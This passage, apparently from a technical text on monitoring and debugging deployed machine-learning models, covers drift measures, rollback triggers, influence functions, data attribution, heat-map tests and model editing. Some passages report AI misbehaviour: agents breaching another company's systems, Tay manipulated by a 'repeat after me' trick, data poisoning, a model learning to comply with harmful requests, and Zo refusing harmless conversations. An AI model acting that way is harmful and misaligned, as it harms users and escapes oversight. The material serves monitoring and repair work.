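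Replays can still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a million replays. The chance of missing it is about 90 per cent, the same as for 1,000 tests and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, because the ratio is the same.

The method would have been less helpful for Tay. Microsoft had many conversations from XiaoIce, but they were in Chinese and came from a different population of users. A replayed user also can't react to the new model. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they were studying ordinary ChatGPT traffic. An attacker, by contrast, will change the next message to exploit an encouraging reply.

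### Watching a live model

After release, developers can see what users actually do, but they have to notice quickly when something goes wrong. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* is based on interviews with 18 engineers about how they do this. They worked at companies of all sizes, on products including chatbots, self-driving cars and banking software.

Each interview lasted between 45 and 75 minutes. The researchers sorted passages from the transcripts into themes and used the gaps they found to decide whom to approach next. By the sixteenth interview, the main themes were familiar. The sample is small and began with the researchers' own contacts. They recruited participants in 2021 and 2022, before chatbots built on large language models became common. The study gives a good picture of what engineers do, but it can't be used to estimate how common each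 practice is.

#### Inputs and drift

The simplest checks are on the incoming data. Software can verify that every record has the expected fields and that numbers fall within plausible limits. One engineer described finding only 40 states in data meant to cover all 50 American states. At the kettle shop, a check on the length of emails would quickly expose a script that cuts them all off after 200 characters.

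Drift calls for a comparison over time. A developer divides the inputs into categories, records the share in each during a normal period, and measures how far the current shares have moved. One common measure, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences:

D = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

Here p₁ is the first category's share in the normal period, q₁ is its share now, and k is the number of categories. D is 0 if the shares haven't changed and 1 if the two periods have no categories in common.

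Before the kettle shop opened its Belgian branch, 97 per cent of its emails were in English, 1 per cent in French and 2 per cent in other languages. Afterwards the shares were 80, 18 and 2 per cent. The differences are 0.17, 0.17 and 0, so D is 0.17, which means 17 per cent of the emails would have to change language to restore the old mixture. With an alert set at, say, 0.10, the shop would learn about the French emails before anyone had counted the misfiled complaints.

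D can rise even when the model is no worse. It may rise by chance in a week with few emails, or every December because people buy kettles as presents. It can also stay at 0 while the model gets worse. If customers start writing "thanks" sarcastically, the words in their emails may be just as common as before, but the right answers will have changed.

A drift measure could have helped Microsoft on Tay's first day. If the share of messages containing "repeat after me" rose from almost nothing to 10 per cent in an hour, staff could have spotted the trick without evaluating Tay's replies. They would not have needed to know the phrase in advance, because software can list the phrases whose use is growing fastest.

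#### Outputs

Output checks examine what the model produces before or after users see it. A check can be a list of banned words, a classifier or another language model. One engineer's team withheld any suggested reply that mentioned a time of day, because the chatbot might invent a shop's opening hours. Another team's model kept failing to recognise the Egyptian president, whose name has many spellings, so an engineer added a rule that looked for similar spellings. Retraining the model would have meant relabelling all the training data.

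Such rules are quick to write but hard to remove. Engineers were afraid to take out old filters even after the model had improved, because other parts of the system might depend on them. After a few years, nobody may know which rule causes a given output.

Automatic checks can make human review affordable. Suppose that 6 of Tay's 6,000 tweets an hour were offensive, and that a classifier caught 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. It would hold back about 65 tweets an hour, of which 60 would be harmless. At ten seconds a tweet, one person could review these in 11 minutes, whereas reading all 6,000 each hour would take 17 people. The classifier would miss about ten offensive tweets over the 16 hours Tay was online, and many more if users found a type of abuse it did not recognise.

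#### Reports and late answers

Users often notice failures first, but Miller and colleagues argue that a web page for reporting problems is not enough for software that learns. Tay's case supports this, because the people who saw its worst tweets first had usually provoked them and had no reason to complain to Microsoft. Reports from well-meaning users can also be slow or vague, as Anthropic's engineers found when complaints about a real fault looked like ordinary feedback.

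Comparing the model's answers with the right ones is more reliable, but the right answers may arrive late. The kettle shop might learn that it misfiled a complaint only when the customer calls two weeks later. One engineer in the interview study said that feedback was always at least two weeks behind and sometimes never came. Another engineer's company hired freelancers to label about 20 examples a day.

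Twenty labels a day are enough to notice a doubling of the error rate, but too few to find rare failures quickly. If the shop's classifier normally gets 6 per cent of emails wrong, a week's 140 labels should contain about eight errors, or about 17 if the rate doubles. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the freelancers would need more than a year to find the first case.

#### Release in stages

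Most of the larger companies in the interview study released a new model gradually, first on test machines, then to a small share of users, then to more. They went through one to four stages before releasing it to everyone. Software gathered the figures, but an engineer usually reviewed them and decided whether to continue.

If a service has a million conversations a day, releasing a new version to 1 per cent of them gives the developers 10,000 real conversations a day. A failure that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations has about a 63 per cent chance of appearing on the first day, and will probably harm one or two people instead of 100. Because the other 99 per cent of users still have the old version, developers can compare the two under the same conditions. A busy news day, for example, should affect both.

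Some engineers also used the failures they found to improve later tests. At one company, every failed prediction went into a queue that three people reviewed once a week. Analysts then collected similar examples and added them to the test data.

Microsoft released Tay to the public on three services at once. A smaller first audience would have limited the damage, but it might not have included anyone from 4chan, so a quiet first week would not have shown that Tay was ready for Twitter. Testing in stages is even less reliable when a model learns from its users, because the model keeps changing after it passes the first stage. A hostile crowd may teach it very different things than a few hundred friendly testers did.

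#### Alerts and automatic stops

Developers can't watch every measurement all day, so they choose a threshold for each and have software alert them when a measurement crosses its threshold. At several companies, one engineer is on call for a week or two at a time and handles the alerts. Choosing the thresholds is the hard part. An engineer at a large cloud-computing company said the software was easy to build, but "no one knows how to set" the values.

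If the thresholds are too strict, the alerts become useless. If 200 measurements each give a false alarm on 1 per cent of days, the engineer on call gets about two false alarms a day. One interviewee estimated that 90 per cent of alerts did not need immediate action, and others admitted that people ignored or silenced them. New engineers at one company found the alerts so intimidating that they spent their first shifts accompanying a colleague. The company was also building a model to predict which alerts deserved attention.

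For some failures, developers can calculate a sensible threshold for withdrawing a new version. Suppose a filter normally flags 2 replies in every 10,000, and the new version gives 10,000 replies an hour. Two flagged replies an hour are then normal, and three or four are not surprising. If the team agrees to withdraw the new version after any hour with eight or more, a version no worse than the old one will trigger a withdrawal by chance about once in 38 days. If the new version is five times as bad, the team has a 78 per cent chance of detecting it within the first hour.

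A rule like this is a rollback trigger. It lets the team make the decision calmly before the launch, rather than argue about it during a failure. The team must have something to return to, and several interviewees kept an older or simpler model ready for this purpose. The trigger also works only for failures that software can count, so it would probably have missed Tay's captions.

Monitoring can fail even at a leading AI company. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to discover that AI agents it was testing had breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and it later conceded that early signals could have prompted a faster response (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule, under which staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes after a problem is detected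 and the work will pause automatically if they don't resolve it. The rule can speed up the response to a problem, but only once the software has detected it.

### From an alert to a cause

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), the most recent survey of the field, suggests that developers have become much better at detecting problems than at explaining them. Its searches of academic databases and the wider web found 6,860 separate items, of which it kept the 60 that dealt with monitoring in real use. Following citations added 34 more. Of the resulting 94 sources, 37 were academic publications, and the other 57 were mostly preprints and the websites of companies that sell or give away monitoring tools.

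The review divides monitoring into six stages: defining what to measure, observing the system, detecting deviations, notifying someone, analysing the cause and responding. Software does most of the detecting and notifying. People still do much of the defining and nearly all of the analysis, usually by reading logs and comparing groups of examples.

Finding the root cause among several connected components was the difficulty that the sources mentioned most often. It appeared in 31 of them, just ahead of unclear responsibilities and missing skills, with 30. Few of the sources offered direct help with it. One reason is that most tools watch only part of a product. Naveed and colleagues distinguish five layers:

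- the preparation of data
- the model itself
- the software that lets an AI agent plan and use tools
- the servers
- the application that people use.

None of the 94 sources covered all five, and only eight covered four. A tool that monitors the model's answers can detect a sudden change in them, but the fault may be in data that another team prepared.

Automatic responses are limited too. Most block an unacceptable output or retrain the model without a diagnosis of the cause. Retraining makes sense when the model encounters new vocabulary, but not when somebody is poisoning the data, because the retrained model will learn from the attackers' examples.

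The review also casts doubt on how well the tools work. Of 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported only tests on stored data or in controlled conditions, and nine had evaluated monitoring on a live product. The evidence is weakest for language models and other systems that generate content, where 33 of 50 sources were tool websites. Several of these websites advertise large numbers of customers, but that does not show that their tools find faults.

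These figures count publications, not how often monitoring fails in practice, and companies may have good diagnostic methods that they do not publish. But the interviews are consistent with the figures. Engineers described most of their bugs as one-off problems with no standard method of diagnosis. In one case, a programmer had swapped two variables in the code that prepared training examples. The model's training accuracy was still high, and the team found the mistake only because a colleague happened to read the code carefully.

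Naveed and colleagues recommend giving each request an identifier that follows it through every component, so that an engineer can reconstruct what happened to it. They also suggest testing the monitoring by deliberately corrupting data or breaking a component, then checking whether the alerts lead an engineer to the fault and how long that takes.

The kettle shop could run an equivalent test by deliberately mislabeling a few hundred old emails, retraining a copy of the classifier on them, and waiting for the alarm. The alarm might well go off when the classifier finds a third fewer complaints. But the engineer on duty could not tell from the alarm alone whether the labels were wrong, a script had cut the emails short, or the customers were happier.

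## Tracing an error to training data or input features

A monitoring alarm leaves an engineer with a pile of wrong answers and several possible causes. A cheap next step is slicing, which means grouping the test examples by a shared feature and measuring the errors in each group. The kettle shop's classifier got 940 of its 1,000 test emails right. Suppose the developer sorts those emails by type and by whether they contain "thanks":

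| Group | Emails | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complaints with "thanks" | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Other emails with "thanks" | 70 | 67 | 96% |
| Complaints without "thanks" | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Other emails without "thanks" | 700 | 690 | 99% |
| All emails | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

Complaints containing "thanks" make up 3 per cent of the emails but 27 of the 60 errors. Average accuracy doesn't show this, and a new version could score 95 per cent overall while getting all 30 of these complaints wrong. *AutoSlicer* (2022) describes engineers checking slices before release to keep a model that does badly on a sensitive group from reaching users.

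The developer above already suspected the word "thanks". Software can search for groups of examples that nobody suspects and on which a model does poorly, but there are many groups to check. Twenty yes-or-no properties define 760 groups by two properties at a time and 9,120 by three. If each of the 760 has a 1 per cent chance of looking bad by chance alone, about eight will. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) therefore looks for groups, which it calls slices, that a person can easily understand and whose poor results are unlikely to be due to chance.

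A search program called SliceLine found a group of test questions that a language model got wrong 93 per cent of the time. The questions came with relatively short texts, shared many words with those texts, and were not dense with names and similar phrases. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) treats such groups only as candidates, because a high error rate for a combination of properties does not show that each one contributes to it.

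Programs that cluster similar errors can also make a model look worse on a kind of input than it is. A program might group a dozen misfiled emails about broken lids, although the classifier files most emails about lids correctly. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites Johnson and colleagues for this warning. They evaluated such programs with human users in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). Models that did badly on the group a program had found often did not do badly on all inputs of that kind. The developer therefore has to collect all the emails about lids and test the classifier on them.

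Finding groups of related errors can require a lot of labelling. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used software to choose which examples a person should check. For several groups of errors in detecting toxic comments, the method needed only 2 to 10 per cent of the available labels.

### Influence functions

Slicing locates the errors, but a developer who wants to correct the data also has to know which training examples caused them. The 2016 tool Psi used the probability of sufficiency to identify those examples. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked the simpler question of how a prediction would change if one particular example were missing from the training data. A shop with 5,000 training emails could answer this for every email by retraining its classifier 5,000 times, leaving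 out a different email each time. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s, estimate the change from a single trained model.

The method starts from the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model is on an example. Training looks for the weights, written θ, that minimize the average loss over all n examples. At that minimum, the examples' pulls on the weights cancel out. Adding a small multiple, ε, of one example z's loss to the average makes z pull harder, so the weights move until the other examples balance it again.

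Two quantities determine how far they move. The gradient, ∇L(z), lists how quickly the loss on z changes as each weight changes. The curvature, H, measures how quickly the pull of the whole dataset grows as the weights leave their best values. The new balance is approximately:

H × (change in θ) + ε∇L(z) = 0

Solving for the change gives:

change in θ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z)

Each example originally counts for 1/n of the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. To find the effect on a test example, one multiplies by the gradient of the loss on that example:

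change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive result means z was helpful, since removing it would make the test prediction worse, and a negative result means z was harmful. An example gets a large score when it affects the same weights as the test example and the rest of the training data does little to constrain them.

#### One number removed from five

A model with one weight, θ, can illustrate the arithmetic. It is fitted to the numbers 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and its loss on each number z is ½(z − θ)². The average loss is lowest when θ equals the mean, which is 2. At that value, the gradient for the 6 is θ − z, or −4, and the curvature is 1. The method therefore predicts that removing the 6 will change the mean by (1/5) × (−4), or −0.8. The true change is −1.0, because the mean of the remaining numbers is 1.

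The prediction falls short because it uses the curvature from all five numbers. Removing the 6 takes away its upward pull on the mean, but it also lowers the curvature from 1 to 0.8. The actual change in the mean is therefore −0.8 / 0.8, or exactly −1.0. The derivation ignores this correction, which is negligible when ε is tiny but not when the removed example is one of only five.

If the 6 were one of 1,000 numbers, the prediction would be only 0.1 per cent too small. But removing a large group brings back the original error. With 800,000 ones and 200,000 sixes, the method again predicts a change of −0.8 from removing all the sixes, while the true change is −1.0. Psi's shortcut had the same weakness, and Koh and Liang left open how to handle such large changes.

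#### Early results

The estimates worked well on small models. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits on 55,000 images, then removed influential images one at a time, retraining after each removal. The actual changes closely matched the predicted ones. For a small neural network that had not finished training, which breaks the method's assumptions, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86.

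Koh and Liang planted a fault in a model that predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital. Three of the 24 children under ten in the training data had been readmitted. The researchers deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model began to misjudge many children in the test set. Its weights did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 patient features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when the researchers traced one wrong prediction back to the training data, they found that each of those four children had influenced it 30 to 40 times as much as any of the other roughly 20,000 patients.

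Influence scores also helped find wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped 10 per cent of the labels on 4,147 emails used to train a spam filter, then simulated a person checking the most influential emails first. This repaired the data with fewer checks than checking the highest-loss emails first or picking emails at random.

An attacker can use the same calculation to cause errors. The researchers separately targeted 591 test images that a network had classified correctly. For each one, they made changes too small to see in one of the 1,800 training images. This caused the network to misclassify 335 of the test images.

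### Why large networks are harder

The five-number example has one best value, which training finds exactly, but neither is usually true of a neural network. Developers generally stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss may be flat in some directions and curve downward in others. The formula divides by the curvature, so a curvature of 0.001 in one direction multiplies an example's apparent effect in that direction by 1,000. Adding a constant to the curvature prevents this, but Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the formula then estimates something slightly different from the effect of removing an example and retraining.

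The true answer is also less definite than it was for the mean, because randomness in training may change the weights more than removing one of billions of examples does. The curvature of a model with a billion weights fills a table with 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The estimate for the mean was off by a fifth even with an exact gradient and curvature, and approximating the curvature can add more error.

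### How far attribution works for language models

Training-data attribution methods score training examples by their contribution to a model's behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations of influence functions on small language models. They trained models in pairs, one on a whole collection of text and the other on the same collection without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the examples ranked highest for it should include many of the removed sentences.

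On average they did, but the success rate varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten top-ranked examples contained the pattern, compared with at most 30 per cent for sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and 35 per cent for facts. For comparison, BM25, an ordinary search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, scored 100 per cent on the "himself" sentences. It did worse than the best influence method on facts, partly because the test left it with little to search for except the name in the answer.

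Some of the apparent misses were reasonable. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", even though it lacks the pattern. It was less clear whether the misses for facts were reasonable. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, such as Paris without France.

Some facts may also lack a short list of sources. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts it had a fair chance to learn. The comparison model, trained without the sentences that linked the two names, failed on 261 of these but still answered about 400 correctly. The filter may have missed some sentences, or the model may have inferred the answers from related text.

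The models in that study were small, but larger models have the same problem. Ruis and colleagues used models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary of the 2025 results, documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

#### Where the signal gets lost

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that one reason for such misses is the repetition of a fact across many documents. They taught a language model invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so they knew exactly which documents each fact came from. With one document per fact, the attribution method TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents. With 50 it found less than 10 per cent, and adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test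 question reduced this to nearly zero. Word search did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive.

The evidence for a fact is often in one or two words of a document, but the usual methods average over every word. The standard loss makes this worse because it multiplies each word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the word. If the model has learned the fact well and gives the crucial word a probability of 0.99, that word's gradient is multiplied by 0.01. An unimportant word with a probability of 0.5 has its gradient multiplied by 0.5, a factor 50 times as large.

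Yu and colleagues used a different loss that removes this factor, and scored each document by its highest-scoring words instead of the average. In one test with a simple attribution method, the standard approach found 1 per cent of the right documents, the new loss found 35 per cent, using only the top ten words found 30 per cent, and both changes together found 100 per cent. These gains are large, but a chatbot's bad habit may not depend on one distinctive word as an invented fact does.

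#### Acting on the scores

For debugging, the important test is whether changing the flagged training examples changes the model. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four language models' tendency to decline unanswerable questions. They selected 2.5 per cent of the training examples by influence score, then either deleted them or counted them twice. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what was expected.

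When the researchers rewrote the answers in the selected examples instead of deleting them, the models' behaviour changed as intended, and generally more than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples. The scores were useful for choosing which examples to edit, but they didn't reliably predict the effect of deleting them. A developer who deletes the top-ranked examples and sees no improvement therefore can't conclude that those examples were irrelevant.

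Attribution is harder still in reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own answers and trains on the scores they receive. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a habit of responding to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word by giving a bonus to some answers that did so. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded answers from training had weakened the habit in all three runs, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect, showing that the habit depended on the rewarded answers.

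The attribution methods seemed to find the training steps behind the habit, with scores more than four times as good as chance. But ranking the steps by the size of their gradients, without reference to the habit, did as well or better in two of three runs. The methods had mostly identified the steps in which the model learned anything at all. Without this comparison, a developer could easily have believed the first result. Results for individual answers also changed from one run to the next, and even when Nautiyal generated new answers from the same model.

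#### A habit traced to its data

A more encouraging case involves OLMo 2, an open language model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines a fault that the model's developers did not introduce deliberately. The 7-billion-parameter version usually refused certain harmful requests, but after a later stage of training it often complied if the request also included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. That stage used about 378,000 pairs of answers, each marked to show which one the model should prefer.

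Goodfire's researchers compared the model's internal numbers for the harmful answers with those for the earlier refusals. They averaged the difference over 150 requests, then looked for training pairs whose two answers differed in the same way. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one declined it, so the training had wrongly rewarded the model for complying.

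The researchers then retrained the model to check the diagnosis. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs reduced harmful responses by 63 per cent, without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, instruction-following and unnecessary refusals. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers instead reduced harmful responses by 78 per cent, with a small loss in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing the data from the four worst reduced harmful responses by 84 per cent. Ranking the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having another language model judge them.

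This is strong evidence because it includes retraining, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew which habit they were looking for and had copies of the model from just before and just after it appeared. The source of the habit was also fairly concentrated in the data. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues, who found that flattery was spread so widely through a set of preference data that a similar method could not filter it out without removing much of the data.

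Commercial developers have also used attribution. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Anthropic found in 2025 that particular datasets had caused its model Claude to state details from fictional scenarios about misbehaving AI. For a developer with access to the training data, a word search is a sensible first step because it takes little computation and sometimes outperforms more elaborate methods. The examples it finds are only possible causes until someone changes them and retrains the model.

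### Which parts of the input mattered

Feature attribution traces a prediction to the input instead of the training data. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) describes it as estimating how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. For the kettle shop's classifier, this is simple arithmetic. In "Thanks for nothing, the kettle arrived broken", "thanks" contributed −1.5 and "broken" +0.9, so "thanks" caused the wrong answer.

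In a neural network, the effect of one word or pixel depends on the others, so no input makes a fixed contribution to the output. Gradient methods measure how much the output would change after a tiny change to each pixel. Other methods, such as LIME, change parts of the input, record the network's outputs, and fit a simple model to the results. A third group works backward from the output, using special rules to divide the credit at each layer. For an image, the result is usually a heat map in which the brightest areas had the most effect.

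Developers can also measure how much a feature matters across a whole test set by shuffling its values among the examples and seeing how far accuracy falls. At the kettle shop, shuffling the counts of "thanks" would show how much the classifier relies on the word, but not whether relying on it is a mistake.

#### Planting bugs to test the heat maps

Heat maps look persuasive, so it is important to know whether they help anyone find a fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted known bugs in image classifiers and compared feature-attribution methods from all three families.

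To create one bug, researchers put every bird in the training images against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The classifier learned the backgrounds so well that it could sort pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them with 97 per cent accuracy. To create another, the researchers gave 10 per cent of the training images the wrong label. They also reset some of a trained network's weights to random values, as a coding error might, and gave networks images of a kind they had not been trained on.

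The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Each person saw photographs, the model's answers and heat maps from one of three gradient methods. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. A sound model got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 for the three methods.

| Planted bug | Heat maps | Testers |
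|---|---|---|
| Misleading backgrounds | Highlighted the background | Were unsure; median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 |
| Wrong training labels | Looked much the same as with the right labels | Rejected the model because its answers were wrong |
| Reset weights | Hardly changed with some methods | Rejected the model because its answers were wrong |
| Unfamiliar images | Could look the same as a suitable model's | Rejected the model because its answers were wrong |

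The heat maps were most useful for the background bug, but testers were least sure about that one. Most noticed that the model was using the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway. They recognised the other three bugs from the model's wrong answers, which they could have done without heat maps. The researchers acknowledge that people might rely more on heat maps in a task they know less about than dogs.

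Some methods map which input features influenced a model's output by passing that output back through the network under special rules. Several of them produced nearly the same map after researchers randomised the network's upper layers, so maps like these can't be used to find faults in those layers.

The 2020 tests used image classifiers and a bug that the researchers knew was easy to see. In a 2022 follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens when the user does not know which misleading signal to look for. The explanation methods were ineffective, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Feature attributions could also suggest that a model relied on a misleading signal when it did not. Heat maps are therefore better for checking a particular suspicion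 than for finding an unknown fault. A developer who suspects the background can test this more directly by changing it and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

### AI agents that diagnose the workflow

Each of these methods examines one part of the problem, and someone has to decide which to use and how the results fit together. Developers have begun to give some of that work to AI agents. *DeepFix* (Seydou and Sharma, 2026) presents an open-source tool that examines the data, its split into training and test sets, and the trained model.

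DeepFix first runs up to 80 ordinary tests on the developer's computer, using an existing program called Deepchecks. Of these, 44 are for tables of data, 19 for text and 17 for images. They check for problems such as duplicate records, contradictory labels, test examples that also appear in the training data, and groups on which the model does badly. DeepFix then sends a summary of the results to a server.

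In one debugging system, three agents built on language models work in parallel. One examines statistics about the dataset, another interprets the test results, and a third looks at information about the saved model, such as its design and number of weights. A fourth agent combines their findings, proposes causes, and searches the web for advice on good practice. It then ranks the problems by severity and confidence and recommends repairs in plain language.

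Seydou and Sharma report one industrial case, a consulting project to measure food waste from photographs for an unnamed company. DeepFix found that 75 per cent of the labels in the test set did not occur in the training data, so the model could not have learned them. It also found large differences in brightness and colour between the training and test images. It recommended splitting the data again and taking the photographs in a standard way. Seydou and Sharma say that finding the differences in brightness and colour by hand would have meant looking through hundreds of images.

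The diagnosis is plausible, but Deepchecks had already measured the mismatched labels and colours. The agents connected and explained those measurements, and one successful project does not show how often they do this correctly. Seydou and Sharma also mention interviews and demonstrations, but give no rate of correct diagnoses or false alarms. They plan to compare DeepFix with simpler tools, including fixed rules in place of the language models, and to study 30 users. Their target is to produce a diagnosis in under 60 seconds.

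DeepFix's agents can invent explanations, so a person still has to check the report. Sending information about a private model to an outside AI company may break confidentiality rules, but developers can avoid this by running DeepFix with a language model on their own machines. Because the agents receive summaries instead of the raw data, DeepFix might show a chatbot's developers that their test conversations differ from their training conversations, but not which messages led to an offensive reply.

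## Correcting a model and checking the correction

Developers often have to act before they have fully diagnosed the fault, because users are still seeing the bad output. The remedies differ in how quickly they work and how much of the fault they leave in place. The times below are rough figures for a company with a large chatbot, but the kettle shop could retrain its small classifier in minutes.

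| Remedy | What changes | Time needed | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The version in service | Minutes to hours | Faults that the earlier version shares |
| Filter or blocklist | Which messages get through | Minutes to hours | Everything the model has learned |
| New system prompt | The model's standing instructions | Minutes to hours | The weights |
| Retraining on corrected data | All the weights | Weeks to months | Faults outside the data |
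| Further training on chosen examples | The existing weights, usually by small amounts | Hours to days | Most of what the model learned earlier |
| Weight editing | Selected weights | Seconds to minutes per edit | Related information elsewhere in the model |
| Unlearning | The weights | Hours to days | Often the unwanted knowledge, in a less accessible form |

### Remedies outside the weights

A rollback is often the best first step because it requires no diagnosis beyond knowing which version last worked. But it undoes every improvement since then, and it can't repair a fault that the earlier version already had. It can also fail if the old model expects data in a format that the other software no longer supplies.

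A filter is nearly as quick and more selective. The simplest kind, a blocklist, withholds any message that contains a listed word or phrase. Suppose the kettle shop's new chatbot writes 10,000 replies a week, 20 of them offensive, and the shop uses a short blocklist of insults and threats. The list catches 12 of the offensive replies and misses eight. It also blocks 60 harmless replies, such as "Limescale will kill your kettle", so five out of every six blocked replies are harmless.

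The shop then doubles the list. It now catches 15 offensive replies but blocks 300 harmless ones, which is 80 more false alarms for each of the three extra catches. No list of this kind will catch "People like you deserve cold tea", because every word in it is harmless on its own.

#### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

A block meant as a stopgap can last for years. In June 2015 Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised and removed the label. In 2018 Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* described a test with 40,000 pictures, many of animals. The service could find pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking those words.

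In *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas*, Grant and Hill (2023) tested Google Photos again for The New York Times, using a collection of 44 pictures. Eight years after the original complaint, the app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas. Apple's photo software had much the same gap.

The block prevented Google Photos from repeating the insult. It also removed the easiest way for outsiders to learn whether the classifier still confused Black people with gorillas. Two former employees told Grant and Hill that Google had trained the system on too few pictures of Black people, a fault that better data could correct. Proving that the correction worked well enough to restore the label would be much harder. To be 95 per cent confident that the error affects fewer than 1 in 10 million pictures of people, testers would need to run the classifier on about 30 million such pictures and find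 no errors. Few people need to search their photographs for gorillas, so a permanent block may be the sensible choice.

#### Zo and the blocked subjects

Microsoft went further with Tay's successor, Zo, which avoided whole subjects such as politics and religion. In July 2017 BuzzFeed News asked Zo about healthcare, and it replied that the Qur'an was "very violent". Microsoft said that such replies were rare and that it had acted to prevent them. A filter that looked for sensitive words in the user's message would have found none in that question.

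Zo also refused harmless conversations. In Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, Stuart-Ulin (2018) reported that Zo replied sympathetically when she said she was being bullied. When she said she was being bullied for being Muslim, it answered that it had no interest in discussing religion. For a time, it also reacted badly to the names Iraq and Iran in a greeting.

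The filter therefore made the chatbot work less well for some of the people it was supposed to protect than for everyone else. An invariance test like those in CheckList, which changes one detail and compares the answers, would have revealed this with a few dozen sentences.

#### New instructions

Developers can change the system prompt to describe the behavior they want in ordinary language, which can cover cases that no list of words would catch, and they can reverse the change at once. But the rest of the conversation also influences the model, so it may neglect the instruction after many turns or when a user insists on something different. The instruction also applies to every conversation, including those that had no problem, which is how Anthropic's line about shorter replies lowered its coding assistant's performance. Customers who use the same model with their own system prompt don't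 receive the correction.

### Remedies that change the weights

When bad data caused the fault, the most direct remedy is to retrain the model on corrected data. But retraining can introduce new mistakes, and the original fault can remain if the developers missed some of the bad examples, as with the five mislabelled cars. Retraining a large language model from scratch costs so much that companies rarely do it to correct one behaviour.

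Developers usually correct a chatbot's behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training the existing model further on a much smaller set of examples. They write or collect good answers to the kind of request that went wrong, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones. The correction may be too narrow, so that the model fails again when the wording changes, or too broad, so that it starts refusing ordinary requests.

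#### Editing one fact

Weight editing tries to avoid this by changing only the relevant weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a well-known method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. For example, a developer might use it to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, because the effect of the edit is easy to see when the new statement is false.

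The developer first finds out where the model retrieves the answer. For example, a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". The developer runs the sentence again with the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower" scrambled, so the model no longer predicts "Paris", and then restores the original internal values one layer and token at a time. If restoring a value brings "Paris" back, that location is important for retrieving the answer. Meng and colleagues found that these locations tended to be in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

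One component there takes a list of numbers, k, multiplies it by a table of weights, W, and passes the result to the rest of the model. The developer records k for "Eiffel Tower", averaged over several sentences. A search then finds an output, v, that makes the model say "Rome" while changing as little as possible about what it takes the Eiffel Tower to be. The last step changes W so that k produces v:

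new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

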